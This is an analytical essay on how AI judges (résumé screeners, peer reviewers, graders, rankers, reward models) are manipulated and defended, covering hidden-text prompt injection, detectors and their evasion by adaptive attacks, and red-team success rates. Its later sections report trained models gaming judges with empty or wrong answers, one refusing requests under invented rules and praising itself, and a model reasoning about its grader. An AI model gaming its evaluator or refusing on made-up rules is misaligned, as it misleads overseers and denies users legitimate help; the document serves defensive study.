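Lin recommended checking a manuscript's text layer, the text that software can copy out of the file, against an image of the page. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that makes this comparison. The program looks for passages that resemble instructions to a language model. For each one, it makes an image of the smallest part of the page that should contain the passage, runs character-recognition software on the image, and lists the words that are in the text layer but not in the image.

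Suppose the text layer of a résumé has the line "Python SQL Kubernetes Terraform", but the last two words are white. The character-recognition software reads only "Python SQL". If *T* is the set of words in the text layer and *V* the set of words in the picture, the hidden words are those in *T* but not in *V*:

*T* − *V* = {Kubernetes, Terraform}

PhantomLint can detect hidden words without identifying how the applicant hid them, because white letters, tiny letters, text beyond the edge of the page and text under a picture all leave the same kind of difference. Murray made 26 test documents using a range of such methods, including a font that draws every character as a blank, and PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all of them.

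This comparison takes much less work than Wu and Davison's four-copy test for cloaking, because a submitted file doesn't change and the program reads each version only once. PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, 18 laptops could check the 22,977 papers that the AAAI conference fully reviewed for 2026 in about a day. But the comparison can't expose a cloaked web page, because an AI agent may receive a copy whose text and picture agree.

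PhantomLint flagged all 113 real documents with hidden prompts that Murray had collected, most of them CVs and preprints, and none of six documents with visible prompts. But Murray had found most of these documents by searching Google for typical injection phrases, and the program looks for similar phrases, so the sample favoured it. Murray also ran it on the 3,257 papers accepted at the 2025 ICML conference, and it flagged three, all wrongly. The organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers, so either the public versions no longer contained them or PhantomLint missed them.

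The program raises so few false alarms that people can check every flag. If 10 of 10,000 papers contain hidden instructions and the program finds them all, it will also flag about nine papers that have none.

A system that converts files to plain text before checking them can't make this comparison, because the conversion discards the words' colour, size and position. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) tested how much this matters in *CrackedPDFs*, using PDFs they had generated. PromptGuard, a detector that received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the files with injections. A detector that combined the text with features of the PDF's structure caught 971 of 973, but also flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files. If the second detector's rates held for résumés, of which about 1% contain hidden text, four out of five flagged résumés would be harmless.

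A third detector scored perfectly on text alone, but only because it had learned to recognise markers that the researchers' software had left in the files. High scores on generated documents can therefore be poor evidence that a detector works. The test also included no injections adapted to the detectors.

### What the comparison misses and wrongly flags

PhantomLint would have missed the two white words in the example above, because they don't resemble an instruction and it would never have compared them with the picture. This is a serious gap for employers, since most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found in résumés was of this kind. Comparing the whole text with the picture would catch such words but cause more false alarms, because character-recognition software can make mistakes anywhere on a page. Zhang and colleagues also built a detector in which a model that reads both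 images and text compares the two versions by meaning, which should reduce false alarms from single misread letters.

The invented lines in this table show four possible results of comparing the whole text.

| Text layer | Picture of the page | Words left over | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python SQL Kubernetes Terraform | Python SQL | Kubernetes Terraform | The applicant hid two skills |
| Müller 2019 | Muller 2019 | Müller | The software misread a letter |
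| Sales by year. Line chart, rising | Sales by year | Line chart, rising | The author described a chart for blind readers |
| World-leading expert in SQL | World-leading expert in SQL | None | The applicant exaggerated in plain sight |

Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms at ICML involved letters that English doesn't use, and the third involved very small print. Descriptions for blind readers are harder to handle, because the text really is invisible and the author has a good reason for including it. Google's exemption for such text depends on its purpose, which a program that finds hidden text can't determine, so a person has to read the descriptions.

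Scanned documents often contain an invisible copy of their words so that people can search them. A rule against all invisible text would flag every such scan, but comparing the copy with the picture would flag only the scans where the two don't match.

This kind of comparison can't detect the exaggeration in the last row or the reworded abstracts that Li and colleagues tested, and it may even encourage visible manipulation. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) tested filters that caught 94.4% of injected instructions without flagging any clean résumé. Every instruction they missed was visible. Barach calls this a dilemma for applicants, because a recruiter may read an instruction that the filters miss. But that risk deters applicants only if somebody reads the résumés that score well, and it doesn't deter the boasting that recruiters expect.

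### Evidence that somebody else wrote

PageRank helped because a page's owner did not control most of the links to it. Few AI judges have comparable outside evidence. A résumé screener usually reads only what the applicant wrote. An employer could ask for a supervised work sample or call a former manager, but both cost far more per applicant than reading a résumé, so employers tend to save them for a shortlist the AI judge has already helped choose.

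*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer at AAAI that examined each paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages. It could run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It was instructed to use only published work from relevant venues and to disregard preprints, which an author can post at any time without a good conference accepting them. This rule limits the evidence to sources that are hard to get into, like TrustRank's hand-picked seed sites.

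To test the system, Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The full system found 63.9% of them, compared with 42.9% for a single request to the same kind of model. For errors about a paper's significance, where the web search should help most, the figures were 44.8% and 26.0%. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra stages rather than the outside evidence. The planted errors weren't meant to deceive the reviewer, so the test doesn't measure how well the system resists manipulation.

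AAAI limited the damage more simply, by leaving scores out of the AI reviews and giving each paper at least two human reviews as well. An author who fooled the AI reviewer would still have had to convince people. Only 13.8% of committee members who answered a survey said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper. However, an AI review with so little influence also saves people less work.

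*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes judging research mainly by its code. Authors write the code too, so the proposal treats all submitted text, including code comments, as potentially hostile. Still, a program's failure to produce the reported result is harder to dispute than a written claim. An author could submit a program that simply prints the right number, so a reviewer would need to run it on data the author had never seen, which amounts to a small replication.

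| AI judge | Evidence from outside the submission | How an evaluated party could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé screener | Usually none | No need to |
| AI search engine | Other websites, and the search ranking | Buy links, or place text on a reputable site |
| Exam grader | The official answer | Write text that the judge accepts whatever the official answer is |
| AAAI's AI reviewer | Published papers, test calculations and human reviews | Trade citations, or find friendly reviewers |

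Google's rules on links show how people can manipulate outside evidence. They forbid paying for links, trading them, requiring them in a contract, and sending people free products in return for a post with a link. People can obtain citations, references and customer reviews in the same ways. Relying on outside evidence therefore doesn't prevent manipulation, but it makes it harder, because these methods take more effort than editing one's own text and involve another person, who may refuse or tell others.

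### Asking a second model to look for persuasion

A platform can also have a second model check each text for manipulation. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) does this for product listings and web pages that a language model ranks. Its model scores each text from 0 to 1 for five devices: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. Two simpler tests look for unnatural strings of words and exaggerated relevance. The system moves any text it flags to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

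The five scores are combined into one:

*S* = max(weighted average of the five scores, *b*)

Here *b* is 0.5 + 0.6(*m* − 0.65) if *m*, the highest of the five scores, is at least 0.65, and 0 otherwise. The system flags a text when *S* reaches 0.55. A listing that scores 0.8 for attacking its competitors and uses no other device gets 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.59, so the system flags it. A listing that scores 0.5 on all five devices gets 0.5 and passes. The method therefore catches one forceful device more reliably than several mild ones.

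Yu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,152 texts made with Jin and colleagues' method of adding arguments or invented reviews to a listing. Of these, 467 had lifted their target into the top three, and the defence blocked 449 of those 467. It caught nearly all the manipulated texts for Amazon products, but on web pages it caught 50% of those with added arguments and 77% of those with invented reviews. It missed most manipulation of other kinds.

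| Text | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Invented reviews, revised until they worked | 96.2% |
| Step-by-step arguments, revised until they worked | 89.6% |
| Invented expert quotations | 69.8% |
| Added citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Rewriting in an authoritative tone | 2.1% |
| A long list of uses for the product | 0.8% |
| Honest listings and pages | 1.2% |

The system flagged the last three kinds of manipulated text about as often as honest text. The AI filter in GEO-BENCH had a similar weakness. At an error rate of 1.2%, the system would also send 12,000 honest listings to the bottom on a site with a million of them.

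The writers of these texts did not know about the defence. Most of the texts were also very long, and a rule that flagged any listing over 3,437 characters caught more than 80% of them. Yu and colleagues therefore cut the manipulated texts to the length of honest ones. The shortened texts reached the top three in 17.5% to 19% of cases, down from 51%, but the defence now stopped hardly any of them.

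Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, let the attacker adapt more deliberately. They hid instructions in 100 conference papers and had a DeepSeek model review them. The hidden instructions raised the average score from 7.06 to the maximum of 10. When they told the model to look for manipulation first, it detected 99 of the 100 instructions and the average fell to 7.27. They then had another model write new instructions to avoid detection. The reviewing model detected only 24 of these, and the average rose to 8.11.

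In both experiments, evading the detector made the manipulation weaker. A detector can therefore be useful even if it misses most attempts by people who know about it. But its detection rate against people who don't know about it is a poor predictor of how well it will work a year after it becomes widely known.

### Scoring against a false answer

An exam grader with an official answer can use a more direct test. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems* (Liu, Kondo and colleagues, 2025) considers "blind attacks", in which someone who doesn't know the answer submits a text that the judge will accept anyway. The judge scores each submission twice, once against the true answer and once against a deliberately false one. If the question asks which city hosted the 2002 Winter Olympics, the true answer is Salt Lake City and the false one might be "Penguin".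 An honest correct answer passes only the first check. If a submission passes both, the judge is accepting it regardless of the answer, so the system reports an attack.

The researchers took 600 questions from six collections. As the attack, they submitted a slightly reworded version of the question instead of an answer.

| Judge | Attacks accepted with one check | Attacks detected with both checks | Correct answers wrongly reported as attacks |
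|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 95.2% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 98.0% | 2.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 61.8% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 12B | 80.2% | 77.7% | 4.7% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 75.2% | 62.5% |

The method needs a competent judge. LLaMA often accepted the false answer even when the submission was honest, and so reported most correct answers as attacks.

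These figures probably exaggerate both the danger and the success of the defence. The ordinary grading prompt told the judge to accept a submission that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does. The prompt for the second check went further and told the judge to accept paraphrases of the question. The instructions therefore partly explain both the attack's success and its detection. The researchers also did not test an attacker who knew about the second check. Because a capable judge often knows the right answer itself, such an attacker might look for a text that fools the judge only when the official answer is plausible.

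The idea behind the check is still sound, because a score that doesn't depend on the official answer can't measure whether a submission is correct. Papers and résumés have no official answer, but an employer could run a similar check by scoring an accountant's résumé for a plumbing job. An honest résumé should score badly, while one with a hidden order to recommend the candidate might score well for both jobs. Liu and colleagues did not test this version, and it would miss an applicant who had hidden a list of accounting skills.

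### Ignoring the text or punishing its author

Search engines ignored the keywords tag, whoever had written it. Google treats much hidden text similarly. *Google Discounts Hidden Text For Search Rankings But* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2018) quotes John Mueller of Google as saying that the company discounts such text when it ranks pages. The article also reports him as saying that many sites hide text by accident, and that Google's algorithms try to handle such imperfections reasonably. Google's rules still list hidden text as an offence that can lead to a penalty.

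For an AI judge, the equivalent is to delete all invisible text from the file before the model reads it. White text takes almost no effort to add, so an applicant who faces no penalty beyond its deletion may as well keep trying unless deletion is certain. Deleting only the passages that a classifier flags as suspicious can't provide this certainty. Deleting all invisible text can come close, because it doesn't depend on the text's content. The judge could also work only from images of the pages, where, as Zhou and colleagues note, white text would not appear.

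Cleaning also removes some of what honest authors wrote, such as descriptions for blind readers, but only from the judge's copy. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), which studied résumé screening, recommends keeping both the original and the cleaned version for later checks. It also advises employers to watch for cases where the defence makes them reject good candidates.

Removing hidden text before scoring also worked better than having the scoring model look for it. When one model both looked for manipulation and scored the paper, 25 of Zhou and colleagues' 100 papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their normal level, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it, in effect an unplanned penalty. When a separate model found the hidden text and software deleted it before scoring, only three papers scored more than 1.5 points too high, and none scored that far too low.

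Models may not yet reliably ignore hidden instructions on their own. Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 barely reacted to a blunt hidden command, but hidden text laid out like a reviewing guideline raised the average score it gave by 1.24 points. By contrast, Search Engine Land's *Hidden prompt injection* calls the technique a trick that AI has outgrown, except in some academic reviewing software. Its evidence includes a test of a single web page in ChatGPT and Perplexity.

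Visible persuasion is much harder to neutralise, because the judge can't ignore the words it is supposed to assess. Yu and colleagues had a model paraphrase every listing in neutral language before the ranking. Of 51 manipulative rewrites that had reached the top three, paraphrasing stopped 35 and SCI-Defense only 10. But paraphrasing also pushed out 30 of the 44 listings that had reached the top three through harmless changes, such as clearer wording, while SCI-Defense pushed out none. Paraphrasing works without having to detect which listings are manipulative, but it often removes the advantage of good writing too.

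Rejection and retraction penalise the author, which deleting hidden text does not. They suit cases with clear evidence, such as the paper that Taylor & Francis retracted. A persuasive abstract doesn't prove that its author meant to manipulate the judge. It therefore makes sense to delete invisible text from every file automatically, but to punish an author only after a person has read the deleted text and heard the author's explanation. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes a system that does much of this. It strips hidden text, sends other mismatches between the file's text and the visible page to a person, and keeps a record hidden from the reviewers so that it can't influence their opinion of the research.

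### What to publish

Conferences that reject papers for hidden prompts have to announce the rule in advance, but they don't have to disclose how they detect the prompts. Biswas and colleagues published the design of AAAI's reviewing system but withheld the system's exact prompts to make it harder for authors to tailor papers to them.

Keeping the model secret gives only partial protection. Hidden instructions that Zhou and colleagues refined on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's scores by 2.72 points, though instructions refined on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15. The case for keeping a classifier's threshold secret, as search engines did, is stronger. Yu and colleagues published theirs, which lets other researchers check the work, but a platform that adopts the method would do well to choose its own threshold and keep it private.

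Comparing a file's text with the visible page depends much less on secrecy. PhantomLint's code is public, and an author who reads it can avoid the phrases it looks for. But if the program compared the whole document, the author would have to hide words from people without also hiding them from the character-recognition software. A journal can also show an accused author which words are in the text but not visible on the page, and the author can look for them in the file. This gives the author much more to check than a classifier's score would.

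## Where the comparison with search breaks down

Search engines built their defences against false evidence, such as repeated keywords and bought links. An AI judge can also be manipulated with instructions, because it can mistake part of a document for an order from its operator. If a web page in 1997 had included the sentence "Rank this page first", AltaVista would have counted it as a few more words. Website owners could give crawlers some commands, such as not to index a page, but none that raised a page's ranking.

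### Orders and evidence in one stream

*LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) compares prompt injection with a weakness in the old telephone network, which carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so someone who whistled the right tone into a phone could control the switch. In the 1980s a new standard, Signaling System 7, moved the signals to a separate channel, and whistling no longer had any effect.

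Databases had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a form that asks for a name. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which give the database the command and the user's text separately, so that it never runs the text as a command. The NCSC sees no equivalent for language models and thinks it very possible that nobody will eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

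An AI judge has to interpret a manuscript to assess it, and it interprets the operator's criteria through the same process, so developers cannot keep the manuscript away from the part of the system that follows instructions. They can keep data separate from instructions in a telephone switch or a database, because those systems can carry a conversation or store a name without interpreting it.

### How often embedded instructions succeed

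Models' resistance to attacks has improved a great deal. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report from September 2026, includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Gray Swan chose attacks that people had written for public competitions and that worked on several models. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others.

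OpenAI published figures for its GPT-5.6 models in August 2026. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded against the Sol version. Attacks on an AI judge are usually placed inside the material it reads during a task, and attacks of that kind succeeded in 2.9% to 3.8% of cases across three versions.

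A fixed collection of attacks can make a model look safer than it is. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards, and that the attack success rate in Gray Swan's test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September system card added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model.

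Gray Swan also used a program that learns from its failures. It trained the program on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. Against Fable 5.1, 9.3% of the attempts succeeded, and the program broke 31 of the 40 scenarios at least once. When Anthropic added detectors that inspect incoming text, the success rate fell to 2.1% and the number of broken scenarios to 18. Against Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, only 0.3% of attempts succeeded and 7 scenarios were broken, even without the detectors. A more capable model therefore isn't always harder to manipulate.

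Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive, because real attackers seldom know the exact set-up, and they risk discovery with each attempt. A job applicant can usually try an employer's system only once. But an applicant who guesses which model the employer uses can practise on it privately, as Li and colleagues did with abstracts.

All these tests involve AI agents, and most of the attacks try to make an agent do something harmful, such as send private data to a stranger or delete files. A separate program can block such actions, and Anthropic uses one in its coding product. If an AI judge is manipulated into giving a paper 8 instead of 5, a program could not recognise the score as forbidden, because 8 is an ordinary score. The manipulation can also be much subtler than an order to leak data, like the imitation reviewing guideline that raised GPT-5's scores in Zhou and colleagues'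 experiment. The low rates for agents are only a rough guide to how well the same models resist manipulation as judges.

### A judge that can report the attempt

A language model's ability to understand instructions also helps the defence. Unlike a program that counts keywords, a capable model can recognise a hidden instruction as an attempt to influence it, ignore it and report it to the operator. Anthropic's *Prompt injection defenses* describes classifiers that look for commands in hidden text, altered images and deceptive buttons, and that change the model's behaviour when they find one.

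An instruction to an AI judge is also easier to recognise than false evidence. A page that uses "apple" 36 times may be spam or just badly written, but few honest résumés contain instructions to the program that reads them. AltaVista would have counted such an instruction as harmless words, whereas an AI judge can report it and give the employer a reason to reject the applicant. The operator has to ask for such reports, however, because a screening system that returns only a number cannot include a warning.

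Even if AI judges learned to ignore every embedded instruction, and so became immune to prompt injection, the evaluated party could still supply false or slanted evidence, as websites already could with search engines. In *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2025) got four small open models to rank products higher by adding short, natural-sounding text to the products' descriptions.

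### One document from a stranger

Search engines got much of their information about a page from other pages. They could identify a link farm because its members linked to one another, and a spam site because hundreds of its pages had almost the same number of words. They could also crawl the site again a week later. An employer, by contrast, often receives a single résumé from someone it has never heard of, and a journal may receive a single manuscript. Neither document contains the patterns that search engines used to identify spammers.

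Companies that supply screening software see far more applications. With a collection as large as the one Zhang and colleagues studied, they could notice if many applicants had copied the same hidden paragraph. A large publisher could also compare submissions across its journals. These organisations can look for spam in some of the ways a search engine does, but they can still take little away from an applicant they catch.

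Google could lower a site's ranking for months, losing the owner visitors every day, but an employer can only reject an applicant caught cheating. An applicant who expected a rejection anyway has little to lose, like a spammer with a disposable domain. If successful cheating gains the applicant 10 and getting caught loses them 1, cheating is worthwhile on average unless the employer catches more than about 91% of attempts.

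The gain and the loss both depend on how good the applicant's chances were. Suppose an honest application leads to an interview with probability *h*, and an application with an undetected trick does so with probability *w*. If the employer rejects everyone it catches, and catches a fraction *p*, the cheat's chance is (1 − *p*)*w*. Cheating stops paying when this is less than *h*, which means

*p* > 1 − *h*/*w*

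In this table of invented applicants, the trick adds 20 percentage points to everyone's chances.

| Applicant | Chance of an interview without the trick | Chance with an undetected trick | Cheating stops paying when detection exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 2% | 22% | 91% |
| Average candidate | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| Strong candidate | 60% | 80% | 25% |

Rejection therefore deters the applicants employers most want to hear from but hardly affects those with little chance. The psychology graduate who spoke to The New York Times got one interview from about 60 applications without hidden prompts, and one for every five applications with them. If the prompts caused the whole difference, which is doubtful, employers would have had to catch at least 92% of such attempts for her to do better without them.

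Employers could make manipulation riskier by sharing the names of applicants they catch. However, if a program mistook leftover template text for a trick, the error would harm an innocent applicant at every firm that used the list, and the applicant might never learn why.

Researchers and lawyers work under their own names for decades, so penalties may deter them better than they deterred most spammers. Deterrence is weak mainly for job applicants, small sellers and others who expect to deal with the judge only once.

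### Who notices a wrong ranking

A searcher who clicks on a spam page sees at once that it is bad, goes back and tries another result. The search engine can record this, and some users report the page. Searchers seldom learn about a good page in 60th place, so they rarely report that kind of mistake. But the page's owner can type in the query and see where it ranks, and many owners complained to Google when their sites disappeared from the results.

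A recruiter who interviews a weak candidate may also realise that something went wrong. The better candidate the cheat displaced usually gets only a rejection, without a score or a list of the other applicants. The employer doesn't interview that person, so it never finds out what it missed. Nobody seems to have measured how often a hidden instruction has kept an honest applicant from getting an interview, and it would be hard to do so from the records employers normally keep.

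| Setting | Who may notice a bad item ranked too high | Who may notice a good item ranked too low |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | Anyone who clicks on it | The page's owner, by searching for it |
| AI-generated answer | A user who checks the sources or buys the product | The owner, by asking the same question many times |
| Job applications | The interviewer | Usually nobody |
| Scientific papers | Human reviewers and later readers | The authors, who know the work and can read the reviews |
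| Court filings | The opposing party, which receives the same file | The losing party, which can read the decision and may appeal |

Of the settings in this table, courts have the best feedback, because the document goes to a party with a strong interest in finding the trick. Journals come next, since authors who get a poor review can object to its reasons or submit the paper elsewhere. But they don't know whether another paper took their place because of a hidden prompt.

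An employer can get some feedback by having a recruiter read a random sample of the applications that the AI judge scored low, without seeing the scores. If 2% of them deserved an interview, a sample of 50 would include at least one of these 64% of the time. If only 0.5% did, that would fall to 22%. Sampling can therefore reveal a common error with fairly little reading, but is likely to miss the occasional candidate who lost a place to someone who cheated.

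The sample also has to be separate from the one the operator used to adjust the judge, or the check can overstate how good the judge is. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 software repositories until it agreed with human assessors 80% of the time. With the same instructions, it agreed with them only 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54.

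### When the evaluated party is a model

Developers also use AI judges to train other models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to each question, a judge scores them, and the training program adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. If the judge gives high scores to a certain kind of bad answer, the model can learn to produce it without anyone looking for the weakness or wanting to exploit it.

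*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes such a case, which researchers found by accident. They were training a model to solve problems, with a large language model as judge, when the training collapsed. The model had begun to write only short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, without the solution itself. The judge consistently accepted these as correct, even though it had the right answer to compare them with.

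A judge may have many weaknesses that training never finds. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that two things have to happen together. The model must produce the flawed answer by chance, and the judge must accept it. If a model writes *N* answers in each step of training, a share *r* of them has the flaw, and the judge accepts a share *a* of those, the number of rewarded flawed answers per step is

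exposure = *N* · *r* · *a*

In one of the experiments, the judge accepted one kind of empty answer 61% of the time and another 90% of the time. If the model writes the first kind in 2% of its answers and the second in 0.5%, then with 256 answers per step the judge will accept about 3.1 of the first kind and 1.2 of the second. This expected number of accepted answers is the flaw's exposure. Training should therefore exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge accepts the second more often. In all four runs with this sort of mismatch, training exploited the flaw with the higher exposure first. In each of the 12 main runs where training exploited a flaw, the first one exploited had the highest exposure. It was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs.

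Lyu and colleagues had to plant the flaws by fine-tuning the model on examples. Before that, only 19 of its 174,760 answers had any of the 14 flaws under study, or about one flawed answer every 36 training steps. Control runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation in 300 steps, so training against an imperfect judge does not always go wrong, at least in short runs with a small model.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with seven others to the same question and gives an accepted answer more weight if the judge rejects the rest. By the researchers' formula, the only accepted answer in a group of eight has seven times the influence of each accepted answer in a group where the judge accepts seven. When a model can't solve a problem honestly, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one rewarded.

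### Rising scores without better answers

Models can also learn to write ordinary-looking answers that are wrong. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics problems. The judges saw each problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. Wang used the correct answers to check results on 200 problems that were not part of the training. The table shows some results for the smaller model after 150 steps.

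| Judge | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model was improving in every row. In one accepted solution by the larger model, every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger judges were harder to fool, but even the best one accepted more answers without any gain in accuracy. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller model showed no clear gain even then, so the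 judge does not explain why it failed to improve. Accuracy did fall sharply under the weakest judges, however.

A stronger judge may lead to more sophisticated deception. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, researchers at Meta and Yale trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that reasoned before scoring. The trained model also did extremely well with much larger judges it had not trained against. On the creative writing part of a public benchmark, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, chose the trained model's answers over those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed the model above several leading models of the period. The researchers read the answers and found that the model had learned to refuse requests, justify the refusal with an invented rule and then praise its own decision.

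The same thing can happen when software revises a model's instructions rather than the model itself. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that change their own instructions and keep whatever raises the judge's score. One change matched the judge's wording and raised the score without adding anything of substance or breaking any rule. This is similar to a website owner adjusting a page's title until its ranking improves, except that no person chose the change.

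Large commercial models show traces of this too. For the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic used software to review summaries of about 1.5 million training episodes. The review found some cases where the model, instead of doing the task, tried to satisfy grading criteria it had inferred. Its written reasoning sometimes included guesses about the grader. A model that reasons about its grader is harder to distinguish from a deliberate cheat than one that has drifted towards empty phrases. However, the review found no clear evidence of unexpected, coherent goals.

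### Why penalties and guidelines work differently in training

Google's penalties could deter website owners who had never received one. An owner who read about BMW's removal might take hidden text off a site before Google found it. Published guidelines worked the same way, by telling owners what to avoid. Both depend on someone who can foresee a loss and decide not to risk it. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's definition of spam as deliberate action, and Perkins's test of why somebody made a change, also assume such a person.

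A developer can deduct points when a detector finds manipulation in a model's answer. If this makes the average reward for one kind of trick negative, training will make that trick rarer, so the arithmetic of the deterrence formula still applies. But the deduction works by changing the model after it has answered, and the effect may not extend to other tricks. If the detector misses a variant, that variant keeps its full reward and training can make it more common. In early trials, the Meta and Yale researchers saw text crafted to obtain a high score, so they told their judge to mark such text down. The model still learned a form of it that the judges accepted.

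Developers have a great advantage over search engines because they control both the judge and the model being trained. They can measure a judge's weaknesses before training, correct the judge, stop the run or discard the model, whereas Google had no such control over spammers. Correcting one weakness may not be enough, though. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one flawed pattern with a fixed rule, and in all four the model learned to exploit a different one. Their exposure formula had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four runs, so a developer could have dealt with those patterns in advance.

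Rules can still apply to the developer. The organisers of a public benchmark could remove a model whose answers exploit the judge, even if the developer did not intend them to. Google similarly penalised J.C. Penney for links that the company said it had not authorised. The threat of removal would give developers a reason to read a model's answers before submitting its scores.
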